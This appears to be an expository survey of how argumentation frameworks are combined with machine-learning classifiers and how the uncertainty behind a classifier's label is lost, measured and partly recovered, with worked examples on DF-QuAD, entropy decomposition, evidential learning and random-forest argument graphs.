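# Using argumentation frameworks to expose the uncertainty in machine learning classifiers

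## Classifiers, argumentation frameworks and how the two were brought together

A classifier is a trained model, developed in statistics and machine learning, that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as marking an email as spam or legitimate. An argumentation framework, which comes from the study of logic and debate, is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges show which argument attacks which. Since the early 2000s, researchers have combined the two, mostly to make a classifier more accurate or to explain its output. The combined systems can also record the evidence that pointed to a different class, which the reported label leaves out.

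### From an input to a label

Cocarascu and Toni (2016), in *Argumentation for Machine Learning*, describe a classifier as a mapping from combinations of features to a set of possible labels. Learning uses examples, each a combination of features with its correct label, to find a mapping that reproduces as many of them as possible and also labels new inputs correctly. They acknowledge that this description ignores probabilistic information. The omission matters for studying uncertainty because most classifiers compute numbers before assigning a label.

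A neural network with three classes produces one raw score per class, say 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which here gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, often computes its class probabilities as the share of trees that vote for each class. Both models then report the class with the highest probability, and this single label is called the point prediction.

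Class probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 lead to the same point prediction as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The probabilities also don't distinguish between sources of uncertainty, since 0.66 can reflect an inherently ambiguous case or a model trained on few similar cases.

### Arguments that attack one another

The standard formal account of argument in computer science comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung defines a framework as a set of arguments and a relation listing which argument attacks which. The definition leaves out the content of the arguments and how anyone arrived at them, so the theory carries over easily to classifiers. An argument can represent a sentence in a debate, a learned rule, the value of a feature or one tree in a forest.

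Given such a graph, someone has to decide which arguments to accept. The rule for doing so is called a semantics. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, explains the main ones through labellings, which assign accepted, rejected or undecided to every argument under two conditions:

- An argument gets the label "accepted" exactly when all its attackers have the label "rejected".
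- An argument gets the label "rejected" exactly when at least one of its attackers has the label "accepted".

An argument that satisfies neither condition stays undecided. Caminada's first example has three arguments in a chain. Argument A is that Ralph goes fishing because it is Sunday. Argument B is that he does not go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he visits his parents. Argument C is that he cannot visit them, because it is a leap year and they are on holiday in leap years. C attacks B, and B attacks A.

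The labelling can be worked out by hand, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks. C has no attackers, so it trivially meets the condition for acceptance and is labelled in. B is rejected because C attacks it. A is accepted because its only attacker, B, is rejected, so Ralph goes fishing. Dung reaches the same result with a function that takes a set of arguments and returns every argument whose attackers are all attacked by that set. Applied to the empty set, it returns {C}; applied to {C}, it returns {A, C}; and applied to {A, C}, it returns {A, C} again. The set no longer changes, so {A, C} is the grounded extension, and the matching labelling is the grounded labelling. Every framework has exactly one grounded labelling. It is the most cautious of the labellings that satisfy the two conditions, because it accepts as few arguments as possible and leaves as many as possible undecided.

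Caution made no difference in the chain, but it does when two arguments attack each other. In an old example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. Three labellings satisfy Caminada's conditions here. One accepts the Quaker argument and rejects the Republican one, one does the reverse, and the third, the grounded labelling, leaves both undecided. If two classes replace the two claims about Nixon, with one argument for each class, the grounded labelling leaves the case unclassified. Other semantics are less cautious. Preferred semantics, which accepts as much as it consistently can, returns the two one-sided labellings and leaves the choice between them open.

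"Undecided" therefore means an abstention that the structure of the attacks permits or forces. Caminada stresses that one cannot abstain wherever one likes. In the fishing example, nobody can abstain on C, because nothing attacks it. "Undecided" also does not mean a probability of one half. The two Nixon arguments stay undecided even if one is far better than the other, because the graph holds no information about their quality. Anyone who wants the better argument to win has to add a preference or a number.

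### Adding supports and numbers

Much of the work on classifiers uses a version of Dung's graph with two additions. A second type of edge, for support, makes the framework bipolar, and a base score between 0 and 1 gives each argument's strength before its supporters and attackers are considered. The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. Its semantics are gradual, which means they give each argument a final strength between 0 and 1, whereas Dung's give a verdict. Supporters raise the strength from the base score towards 1, and attackers lower it towards 0.

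How much attackers and supporters change a claim's strength depends on the formula. The most common one in this field is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues, introduced it in 2016 for choices in engineering design. DF-QuAD removes a sudden jump that could occur in an older formula, QuAD, when a claim with very strong attackers and a strength of 0 gained a single very weak supporter.

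It works in two steps. The first combines all the supporters of an argument into one number S. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, then

S = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

and the same formula applied to the attackers gives a number A. With no supporters S is 0, and with no attackers A is 0. The second step moves the base score b in proportion to the difference:

- if S is greater than A, final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)
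- otherwise, final strength = b − b × (A − S)

In a graph without cycles, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no incoming edges, which keep their base scores, and then works through the rest in order.

Suppose the claim "this applicant will repay the loan" has a base score of 0.5. If it has a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6, the difference is 0.2 and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it has only a supporter of strength 0.2, the difference and the final strength are the same.

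| Supporter | Attacker | S − A | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | none | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| none | none | 0 | 0.5 |

Strong conflict and thin evidence can produce the same final strength because, once the base score is fixed, only the difference between S and A counts. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, write the strength for a base score of 0.5 as 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A). The graph shows which situation an applicant is in, but a loan officer who sees only the 0.6 cannot tell. This matters because the officer should check whether the attacker holds if the conflict is strong, but look for more evidence if the evidence is thin.

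The design problem from the 2016 work shows the same effect in a graph with two layers. The question is whether an automatic building management system or the users should control the ventilation in a room, and every argument has a base score of 0.5. The automatic system has two supporters: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simple settings. Three objections to the point about elderly occupants have a combined strength of 0.875 and reduce its score to 0.06, so it adds almost nothing. The automatic system ends at 0.77, mainly because of the energy argument. User control has one supporter (satisfaction) and one attacker (negligence), each at 0.5, so it stays at 0.5, the same score as an option that nobody had discussed.

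A claim's final strength depends partly on the formula used to compute it. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) compare several formulas in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. In their example, a claim about the effect of AI on employment has a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. With the same graph and starting numbers, DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.19, a semantics called quadratic energy gives 0.37, and one based on Euler's number gives 0.41. Readers should therefore not treat a final strength as a probability without checking it against what actually happens.

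Alfano and colleagues also criticise DF-QuAD in particular. If a claim has no supporters, a single attacker of strength 1 reduces its strength to 0, whatever its base score. If it has at least one attacker and one supporter that both have strength 1, its final strength equals its base score, however many attackers there are.

Quadratic energy does not have these two faults, but it also depends on the difference between support and attack, and it gives both loan cases the same value, 0.52. One of the semantics that Alfano and colleagues propose in its place scales the difference down when there is a lot of evidence on both sides. The loan case with thin evidence still gets 0.52, while the one with strong conflict now gets 0.50. But 0.50 is the base score, so the case with strong conflict has the same value as a claim with no evidence. This problem remains because a single number cannot represent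 both the balance of the evidence and its amount.

People still use DF-QuAD despite these faults. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses it for decisions by language models, and *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses it to judge machine-written summaries of debates. It takes little computation and is easy to follow by hand, and its faults matter little when the reader can see the graph next to the number.

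### How the two fields met

The idea that arguments could represent uncertainty is older than Dung's framework. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 1993) proposed argumentation as a common form for many numerical and non-numerical ways of handling uncertainty. An argument in this system has three parts: a statement (the patient has cancer), the grounds for it (she is elderly and has recently lost weight) and a sign that expresses confidence. The sign can be a number, or just "supported" when no numbers are available.

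The system "flattens" the arguments for a statement into one overall value. Two arguments for cancer with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5 combine to 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.85. DF-QuAD combines supporters by the same rule, which Fox and his co-authors trace to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. They also point out that the rule treats the symptoms as independent, a limitation that later users mention less often. If weight loss is common among the elderly anyway, the rule counts some of the evidence twice. The features of a real classifier are seldom independent, so the warning applies to every argument graph that combines them this way.

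Fox and colleagues defended allowing contradictions, which most logicians of the time tried to avoid. Their system could hold arguments for and against the same statement without treating the clash as an error. They pointed out that flatly contradictory opinions are not unusual in medicine, and they wanted a formalism that could manage contradictions because practical reasoning cannot escape them. The arguments are combined into a single number afterwards, and their grounds remain available to anyone who wants to know what went into it.

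Their arguments came from a medical knowledge base. In *A Hybrid Approach to Pattern Classification Using Neural Networks and Defeasible Argumentation* (2004), Gómez and Chesñevar took arguments from a trained model instead. They started from a practical problem with Fuzzy ART, a type of neural network that groups training examples into clusters, each labelled positive or negative. The clusters can overlap, so a new case may fall into both a positive and a negative cluster. The usual remedy was to choose between them at random.

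Gómez and Chesñevar use arguments to decide how to classify a case that falls in conflicting clusters. Their program records the clusters as facts, and the user adds preference rules, for example that a newer cluster takes priority over an older one, or a small cluster over a larger one that contains it. In their worked example, a new case lies in one positive cluster and two negative ones, one of which is entirely inside the positive cluster. The exchange of arguments then runs as follows.

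1. The case is positive, because it lies in the positive cluster.
2. It is negative, because it lies in a negative cluster.
3. It is positive after all, because the positive cluster is newer than that negative one.
4. It does not really belong to the positive cluster, because a smaller negative cluster inside it also contains the case.

Nothing attacks the fourth argument, so it defeats both arguments for "positive". The argument for "negative" therefore survives, as the argument for Ralph's fishing trip did, and the program returns "negative". If no argument had survived for either label, it would have returned "undecided". A random choice would also have produced a label, but it would not have shown that the clusters disagreed. The exchange of arguments shows both the disagreement and the preference that resolved it, so a user who thinks newer clusters should count for more knows which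 rule to change. The evidence is slight, however, because Gómez and Chesñevar had tried the program only on what they called representative problems, and tests on standard data collections were still under way.

Carstens and Toni introduced numerical scores in 2015, using the output of an existing text classifier as base scores in a QBAF. Cocarascu and Toni illustrate the method with a gloomy tweet that a classifier has wrongly labelled positive. "Positive" starts at 0.6 and "negative" at 0.4. Two further arguments support "negative", one because the tweet contains the word "hate" and one because it contains a negation, and each has a base score of 0.4. Under DF-QuAD the two combine to 0.64 and raise "negative" to 0.78, while "positive" stays at 0.6, so the label changes to "negative", which is correct. The two strengths now add up to 1.38, so they are no longer class probabilities. Rago,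 Čyras and colleagues (2024) report in their survey of the field, *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, that the method made three common types of classifier more accurate on collections of tweets and film reviews.

In a short position paper of 2017, Thimm and Kersting started with the rules that a learning algorithm extracts from data. If the user sets the thresholds low, such an algorithm returns a huge number of rules of the form "if these features, then this class", and many of them contradict one another. Thimm and Kersting kept the contradictory rules and treated them as arguments. Raising the thresholds until the contradictions disappeared would have discarded every weak or rare pattern. *Towards Understanding and Arguing with Classifiers* (Shao, Rienstra and colleagues, including Thimm and Kersting, 2020) describes a plan in which each classification comes with an analysis of why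 the arguments for it prevailed over the counterarguments. Experts can add their own arguments to the same pool.

In these three projects, the conflict was already present in what the machine had learned, as overlapping clusters, competing class scores or inconsistent rules. The argumentation framework provided a way to represent and retain it.

### Three ways of joining them

Cocarascu and Toni sorted the early systems by whether they use argumentation during learning, after it or instead of it. In their 2024 survey, Rago and colleagues sort systems by how closely learning and argumentation are integrated, which is more useful for studying where the uncertainty in a graph comes from.

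Some systems merge the classifier and the argumentation framework into one model, a combination the survey calls synergistic. In 2020, for instance, Riveret and colleagues built a neural network that learns the probabilities of different labellings of an argument graph, with the class as one of the arguments. Any uncertainty visible in such a graph comes from the model itself, since there is no separate classifier.

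In a segmented system, the output of one part is the input to the other. Examples are Gómez and Chesñevar's work with clusters, Carstens and Toni's with tweets, and Thimm and Kersting's with rules. The graph can overrule the classifier, as it did with the tweet. The strengths in the graph then describe the combined system and may reveal little about the original classifier's confidence.

In an approximated system, researchers leave the classifier unchanged and build an argument graph that imitates it at a chosen level of detail, usually to explain it. Fidelity is how often, or how exactly, the graph reproduces the classifier's behaviour. It differs from accuracy, which measures agreement with the truth. If a classifier mislabels 20 cases out of 100 and a graph copies all 100 labels, the graph has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%.

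An argumentation graph can match every label a classifier assigns and still fail to show the classifier's uncertainty, because class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label. Matching labels is easier to achieve and measure than capturing uncertainty, but it does not ensure that the conflict in the graph resembles any conflict inside the model.

Rago and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the three types are not clear cut, and they place several works under two types. Still, a system's type depends strongly on its purpose. Of the 11 works they list that are mainly meant to improve a model, only one is an approximation, whereas ten of the 14 mainly meant to explain a model are at least partly approximations.

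## How uncertainty is lost between a model and its reported label

An argument graph can only show the uncertainty that is still available when someone builds it. Several steps each discard some of that uncertainty before a classifier reports a label.

A classifier's uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from the case itself and more training data would not remove it, or epistemic if it comes from the model's limited knowledge and more data could reduce it. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a classifier that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. If it gives a scan a probability of 50%, the uncertainty may be aleatoric, because the scan is truly ambiguous and half of all patients with such a scan need a cast. Or it may be epistemic, because the scan shows one of two conditions, one that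 always needs a cast and one that never does, and the classifier cannot tell them apart. The score is 50% in both cases, although a better classifier would help only in the second.

### From the training data to the label

The loss begins before training, because most datasets record only one label for each input. Suppose a classifier gives the label "cast" a probability of 50% on each scan in a large group. About half of the scans will carry that label whether every scan is ambiguous or the group mixes two clear conditions, so no training method can tell these cases apart without further assumptions. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a second doctor's opinion on each scan would distinguish them. Two independent doctors would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on a mixture of clear conditions. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) argues more generally that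 a model trained on one label per input can learn the total uncertainty, but not how much of it comes from ambiguous inputs and how much from clear inputs the model can't tell apart.

Classifiers can work with single labels because they assume that similar inputs behave alike. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) use the example of a decision tree, which treats all the training cases in one leaf as tosses of the same coin. If 6 of the 10 cases in a leaf needed a cast, the tree assigns a probability of 0.6 to every new case in that leaf. It would assign the same probability if 600 of 1,000 cases had needed one, so the estimate also omits the number of cases behind it.

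The next loss of uncertainty occurs when a developer keeps only one model. Retraining on a different sample of patients, or from different random starting weights, would produce a model of similar accuracy that may classify this scan differently. The spread of predictions across such models is the most direct sign of epistemic uncertainty, and a developer can't measure it with a single model.

The kept model then turns its raw scores into class probabilities. The scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the softmax example have exponentials of about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, which add up to 11.2. Adding 2.3 to every score makes each exponential about ten times larger and the total about 112, but the class probabilities are still 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax keeps the ratios between the exponentials but discards the overall level of the scores. In an ordinary network this level has no fixed meaning, because training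 optimizes only the probabilities, but some of the methods below train a network to use it as a measure of evidence.

Because only the ratios count, a class can get a high probability by scoring much higher than the others on the list, even if the input resembles nothing in the training data. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) shows a standard image classifier labelling a pelican as a jeweller's loupe with a probability of 86.9% and a pug as a swing with 94.95%. Both photographs come from a collection that researchers assembled to fool such classifiers, so they show that these errors can happen but not how often they do.

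Choosing the class with the largest probability also removes the total uncertainty, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for a class give the same label. The label is only meant to give a decision based on the probability, and the rule is sensible for anyone who only wants to make few mistakes. If 60% of such patients need a cast, always answering "cast" is wrong 40% of the time, while answering at random in a 60:40 ratio is wrong 48% of the time.

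A classifier can use a threshold instead of choosing the label with the highest probability. A hospital that worries more about missed fractures than about unnecessary casts might choose "cast" whenever its probability exceeds 0.3. The label then covers every probability above 0.3, and a reader who does not know the threshold cannot even conclude that the patient probably needs a cast.

### Splitting the total between five models

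If several models are available, their outputs can show how much of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement. The usual measure is entropy. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

The result is in bits. It is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 if p is 0.5. The standard decomposition, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces back to work on information theory from 1965, has three parts:

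- The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average probability.
- The aleatoric part is the average of the models' separate entropies.
- The epistemic part is the difference between the two, also known as the mutual information.

Five models can give "cast" an average probability of 0.6 in different ways. All five might give 0.6, or three might give 1 and two might give 0. The total uncertainty is H(0.6) = 0.97 in both cases. In the first case, each model's entropy is also 0.97, so the epistemic part is 0. In the second, each model's entropy is 0, so the whole total is epistemic. Most real cases fall in between, like the last row of the table.

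| Probabilities from the five models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A system that averages the models' scores and reports the more probable class returns "cast" for all three rows. A doctor who saw three 1s and two 0s would have good reason to ask what the three models detected that the other two did not, while five identical scores of 0.6 show no disagreement to investigate.

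Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether entropy is the right measure of uncertainty and whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up to the total. One difficulty is that entropy assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the same disagreement when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Two models that give 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.03 bits, while two that give 0 and 0.2 have 0.11 bits. The variance of the probabilities is 0.01 in both cases. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance for this kind of reason.

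Changing the measure does not solve every problem. Complete ignorance, where every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, has an epistemic part of only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when models split evenly between probabilities of 0 and 1. Variance also ranks complete ignorance lower, at 0.08 compared with 0.25, because both measures respond to disagreement, which is not quite the same as ignorance.

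### Probabilities of probabilities

Five models give five points, while a second-order distribution describes the spread with a smooth curve that assigns a probability density to each possible value of the class probability. For two classes, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is m = a / (a + b), and its variance is m × (1 − m) / (a + b + 1). The Dirichlet distribution extends it to more classes, with one parameter for each class.

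A classifier that outputs only the mean reports 0.7 for both Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30), although their standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.05. Someone who starts with no preference, which is Beta(1, 1), and then sees 6 patients who needed a cast and 2 who did not arrives at Beta(7, 3). Seeing 69 who needed a cast and 29 who did not leads to Beta(70, 30). Under Beta(7, 3), there is a 9% chance that fewer than half of such patients need a cast, in which case "cast" is the wrong label for the group. Under Beta(70, 30), that chance is below one in 10,000.

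### How researchers measure what is missing

Anyone who uses a class probability to measure uncertainty should first check whether it is accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that predictions made at 70% are right 70% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, we group predictions into bins by their predicted probability, find the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

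The Brier score of a single prediction is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If 70% of patients with a certain scan need a cast, a classifier that gives them 0.7 has an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving 0.5 and 0.30 for giving 1. The true frequency always has the lowest average score, so training with the Brier score leads to class probabilities that match the true frequencies. The score also improves when a classifier separates patients who need a cast from those who don't. If 60% of all patients need a cast, a classifier that gives everyone 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while one that gives 1 or 0 and is always right scores 0.

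More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared two modern types of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). Earlier networks were usually overconfident, but these newer ones tended to be underconfident on images like those in their training data. When such a model reports 70% confidence, the figure is therefore likely to be too low, although the pelican and pug examples suggest this may not hold for unusual images.

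Calibration concerns only the total uncertainty, not its source. In the X-ray example, a confidence of 50% is correct on average whether the scans are ambiguous or the classifier has confused two conditions. Four families of methods are designed to distinguish such sources.

Ensembles compare several models, or several trees, as in the table of five. They are easy to understand, but each added model requires more computation. The uncertainty they detect also depends on how their members differ. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates disagreement caused by the choice of training data from disagreement caused by randomness in training. An ensemble of networks trained on the same data, with only different random starts, cannot directly show how much a different sample of patients would have changed the result.

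Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution on the weights. The developer chooses a prior distribution, training updates it with the data, and each prediction averages over many sets of weights drawn from the updated distribution. The spread of predictions across these sets is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so developers use approximations. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes relatively little computation, repeats the prediction perhaps 50 times, switching off randomly chosen units in a trained network each time. Manchingal and colleagues object that the prior is often arbitrary and can bias the result for a long time when data are scarce.

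Evidential deep learning trains one network to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, so a single prediction gives both a mean and a spread. Each parameter is the amount of evidence the network produces for a class plus a small starting value. With two classes and a starting value of 1 for each, the usual uncertainty score is 2 divided by the sum of the parameters, which gives 0.2 for Beta(7, 3) and 0.02 for Beta(70, 30). The method is fast, but the objection in the next part applies mainly to it.

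Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a distribution. As Barber and Tibshirani (2025) explain in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, the procedure tries each possible label for the new case and scores how badly the case, with that label, fits the rest of the data. Suppose there are 99 earlier cases and the user wants the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. A label stays in the set unless its score is among the ten highest of the 100. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any amount of data, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, so that their order carries no information. However, it holds on average over cases, not for this patient in particular. A set containing both "cast" and "no cast" shows that the evidence does not settle the matter, but not why. *probly* (2026), an overview of these methods,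 notes that conformal prediction cannot clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) tests whether reported epistemic uncertainty is reliable. The test is that the variance between ensemble members' predictions should equal the average squared distance between those predictions and the observed frequency. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, random forests did worst of the methods the test was designed for, while Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method did well. This matters here because a forest's votes are an obvious basis for constructing arguments.

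The gap that the test measures equals the squared difference between the ensemble's average and the observed frequency. If 60% of the patients need a cast, an ensemble of five models passes whether all five give 0.6 or three give 1 and two give 0. Passing therefore shows that the average can be trusted at each level of disagreement, but not that the disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge.

### Can single labels teach a model what it does not know?

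Bengs and colleagues argue that evidential deep learning cannot work as intended, because the usual way of training it rewards false certainty. Developers can train a class probability to match a true frequency, but no dataset contains a correct amount of epistemic uncertainty. They therefore take an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, and average it over the second-order distribution. This average equals the score of the mean plus the variance of the distribution. If 70% of patients need a cast, the average is 0.229 for Beta(7, 3), 0.212 for Beta(70, 30) and 0.210 for a distribution with all its weight on exactly 0.7. Training minimises this average, so it pushes the spread towards zero however many patients are in the training data.

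Some developers average the distribution first and then score the mean. All three distributions then have a loss of 0.210, so the data give no reason to prefer any of them. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proved that many Dirichlet distributions fit equally well in this case. They also found that repeated training on the same data could produce very different ones.

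The common remedy is a penalty that keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow, but the reported uncertainty then depends largely on the penalty the developer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with tosses of a fair coin, measuring uncertainty on a scale from 0 for full certainty to 9.97 for complete ignorance. After ten tosses, the reported uncertainty was 0 with a very weak penalty, 7.38 with a moderate one and 9.96 with a strong one. After 100,000 tosses, enough to estimate the coin's probability almost exactly, it was still 4.87 with the strong penalty.

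Jürgens and colleagues then drew 100 training sets from a known source, trained an ordinary network on each, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as a reference for evaluating evidential networks. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this reference, especially in regions without training data, and changing the penalty did not fix this. They conclude that the uncertainty scores can rank cases but have no meaning as quantities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman looked for any other scoring rule that would reward a model for reporting its uncertainty faithfully and found no meaningful one.

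In one of several replies, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that the method can be read as a form of Bayesian updating in which the network supplies "pseudo-counts" in place of real observations. They accept that the uncertainty need not vanish with unlimited data, and describe it as uncertainty about the class probabilities for one fixed set of weights. This reading makes the formulas coherent, but the counts are still not observations, so an output of Beta(7, 3) does not mean that the network found eight similar patients.

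Another reply, in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), is that the method is a useful heuristic if training stops early and includes a penalty. The evidence supports this for ranking. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) finds that evidential methods can be effective at tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, despite their poor estimates of uncertainty. Researchers are also still developing the method. Yoon and Kim's MoDEX (2026), for instance, combines one Dirichlet distribution per class.

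The most convincing way to separate ambiguity in the data from the model's own uncertainty is to collect more than one label per case. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If a scan is truly ambiguous, the first doctor's opinion doesn't help predict the second, but it does help if the scan shows one of two clear conditions that the model can't tell apart. How much the first answer improves the prediction therefore measures the uncertainty that comes from the model rather than the scan. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per case are enough to separate the two parts under a variance-like measure, and that more labels allow finer estimates. The limitation is that many outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so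 a second independent label can't be collected.

The proofs do not apply to ensembles and Bayesian networks, because their spread comes from retraining or from a prior rather than from a score that penalizes spread. These methods still depend on assumptions and can miss errors that all their members share, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025). If the type of model is too simple for the problem, every retrained version will be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will falsely indicate low uncertainty.

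### What each level of access can recover

People who build an argument graph often have no say in how the classifier was trained, and the uncertainty they can recover depends on how much of the model they can see. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) used different techniques to measure epistemic uncertainty in five types of model. For a random forest they took the variance across its 100 trees, and for a neural network the variance across 50 passes with dropout. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, they trained 20 versions on resampled data. Two models used gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, and had no estimate of their own that was quick to compute, so the researchers used a separate random forest to estimate their uncertainty. Disagreement among that forest's trees can indicate where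 data are sparse, but it doesn't directly measure the uncertainty of the gradient boosting models.

Uncertainty scores from different techniques are hard to compare. On a dataset of wines, the average epistemic uncertainty was 0.083 for the forest, 0.023 for the neural network and 0.0004 for logistic regression, which was the least accurate of the three. A linear model with 11 features hardly changes when retrained on a new sample of several thousand wines, so its score can be low even when its predictions are wrong.

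| Access | What an outsider can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | How easily the label flips when the input changes slightly | The class probability and the split between the two kinds of uncertainty |
| Class probabilities | The total uncertainty, if a check against known outcomes shows good calibration | How much of the total is epistemic |
| Internal weights or votes | Disagreement between trees, or between passes with dropout | What different training data would have changed, and errors common to all the parts |
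| Several retrained models | The spread across training samples and random starts, and an estimate of both kinds of uncertainty | Errors that every retrained model shares |

An outsider who sees only labels can submit many slightly altered copies of an input and count how many get a different label. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, expect frequent flips where the classes overlap and aleatoric uncertainty is high. However, the flip rate measures distance to the boundary between two labels, not the classifier's probability. If a classifier gives 0.55 to every scan in a wide region, the label there never flips. If its probabilities jump from 0.01 to 0.99 at a sharp boundary, labels near the boundary flip easily despite the extreme scores.

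A graph built from only an input and its label cannot recover the probability behind that label. If two classifiers label the same scan "cast", one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, the same method produces the same graph with the same strengths for both. Any probability read from that graph is therefore off by at least 0.24 for at least one of the classifiers.

Collecting more labels does not recover a classifier's probabilities, because different probabilities can produce the same labels. For example, moving every probability above 0.5 closer to 1 and every probability below 0.5 closer to 0 would not change any of a two-class classifier's labels. If the graph's builder also has cases with known outcomes, they can use the graph to estimate how often a label is correct, but this estimate comes from new data and may differ from the probability that the classifier computed.

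## Showing disagreement inside random forests and between models

Anyone with access to the trees in a random forest can see how each one voted and which rule it applied. A developer who keeps several trained models has similar information about each model. In both cases, an argument graph can record the disagreement before a vote reduces it to one label.

### A forest as three layers of arguments

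Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, turn a whole forest into one graph with attacks and supports. Their example is a forest of two trees that diagnoses patients from their age and three symptoms, A, B and C. One of the trees amounts to three rules:

- If A is present, the diagnosis is positive.
- If A is absent and B is present, the diagnosis is positive.
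- If both are absent, the diagnosis is negative.

The other tree also uses age, with a threshold of 35. Every patient satisfies exactly one rule in each tree, called the active rule, and the tree votes for that rule's class.

The bottom layer of the graph holds the feature arguments, one for each value or range that the forest distinguishes. There are eight here, because each symptom is either present or absent and age is either at most 35 or above 35. The middle layer has one rule argument for each leaf of each tree, and the top layer has one class argument for "positive" and one for "negative".

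Feature arguments about the same feature attack each other, since a patient can't be both under and over 35. A feature argument also attacks every rule it contradicts, so "A is present" attacks both rules that require A to be absent. Each rule argument supports the class it predicts and attacks every other class.

The semantics replaces Caminada's two conditions with a majority rule. The supporters of an argument dominate if the accepted supporters outnumber the attackers that are not rejected, and the attackers dominate if the accepted attackers outnumber the supporters that are not rejected. An argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected or its supporters dominate, and rejected exactly when its attackers dominate. Features and rules have no supporters, so a single accepted attacker is enough to reject them, and the majority count matters only for class arguments.

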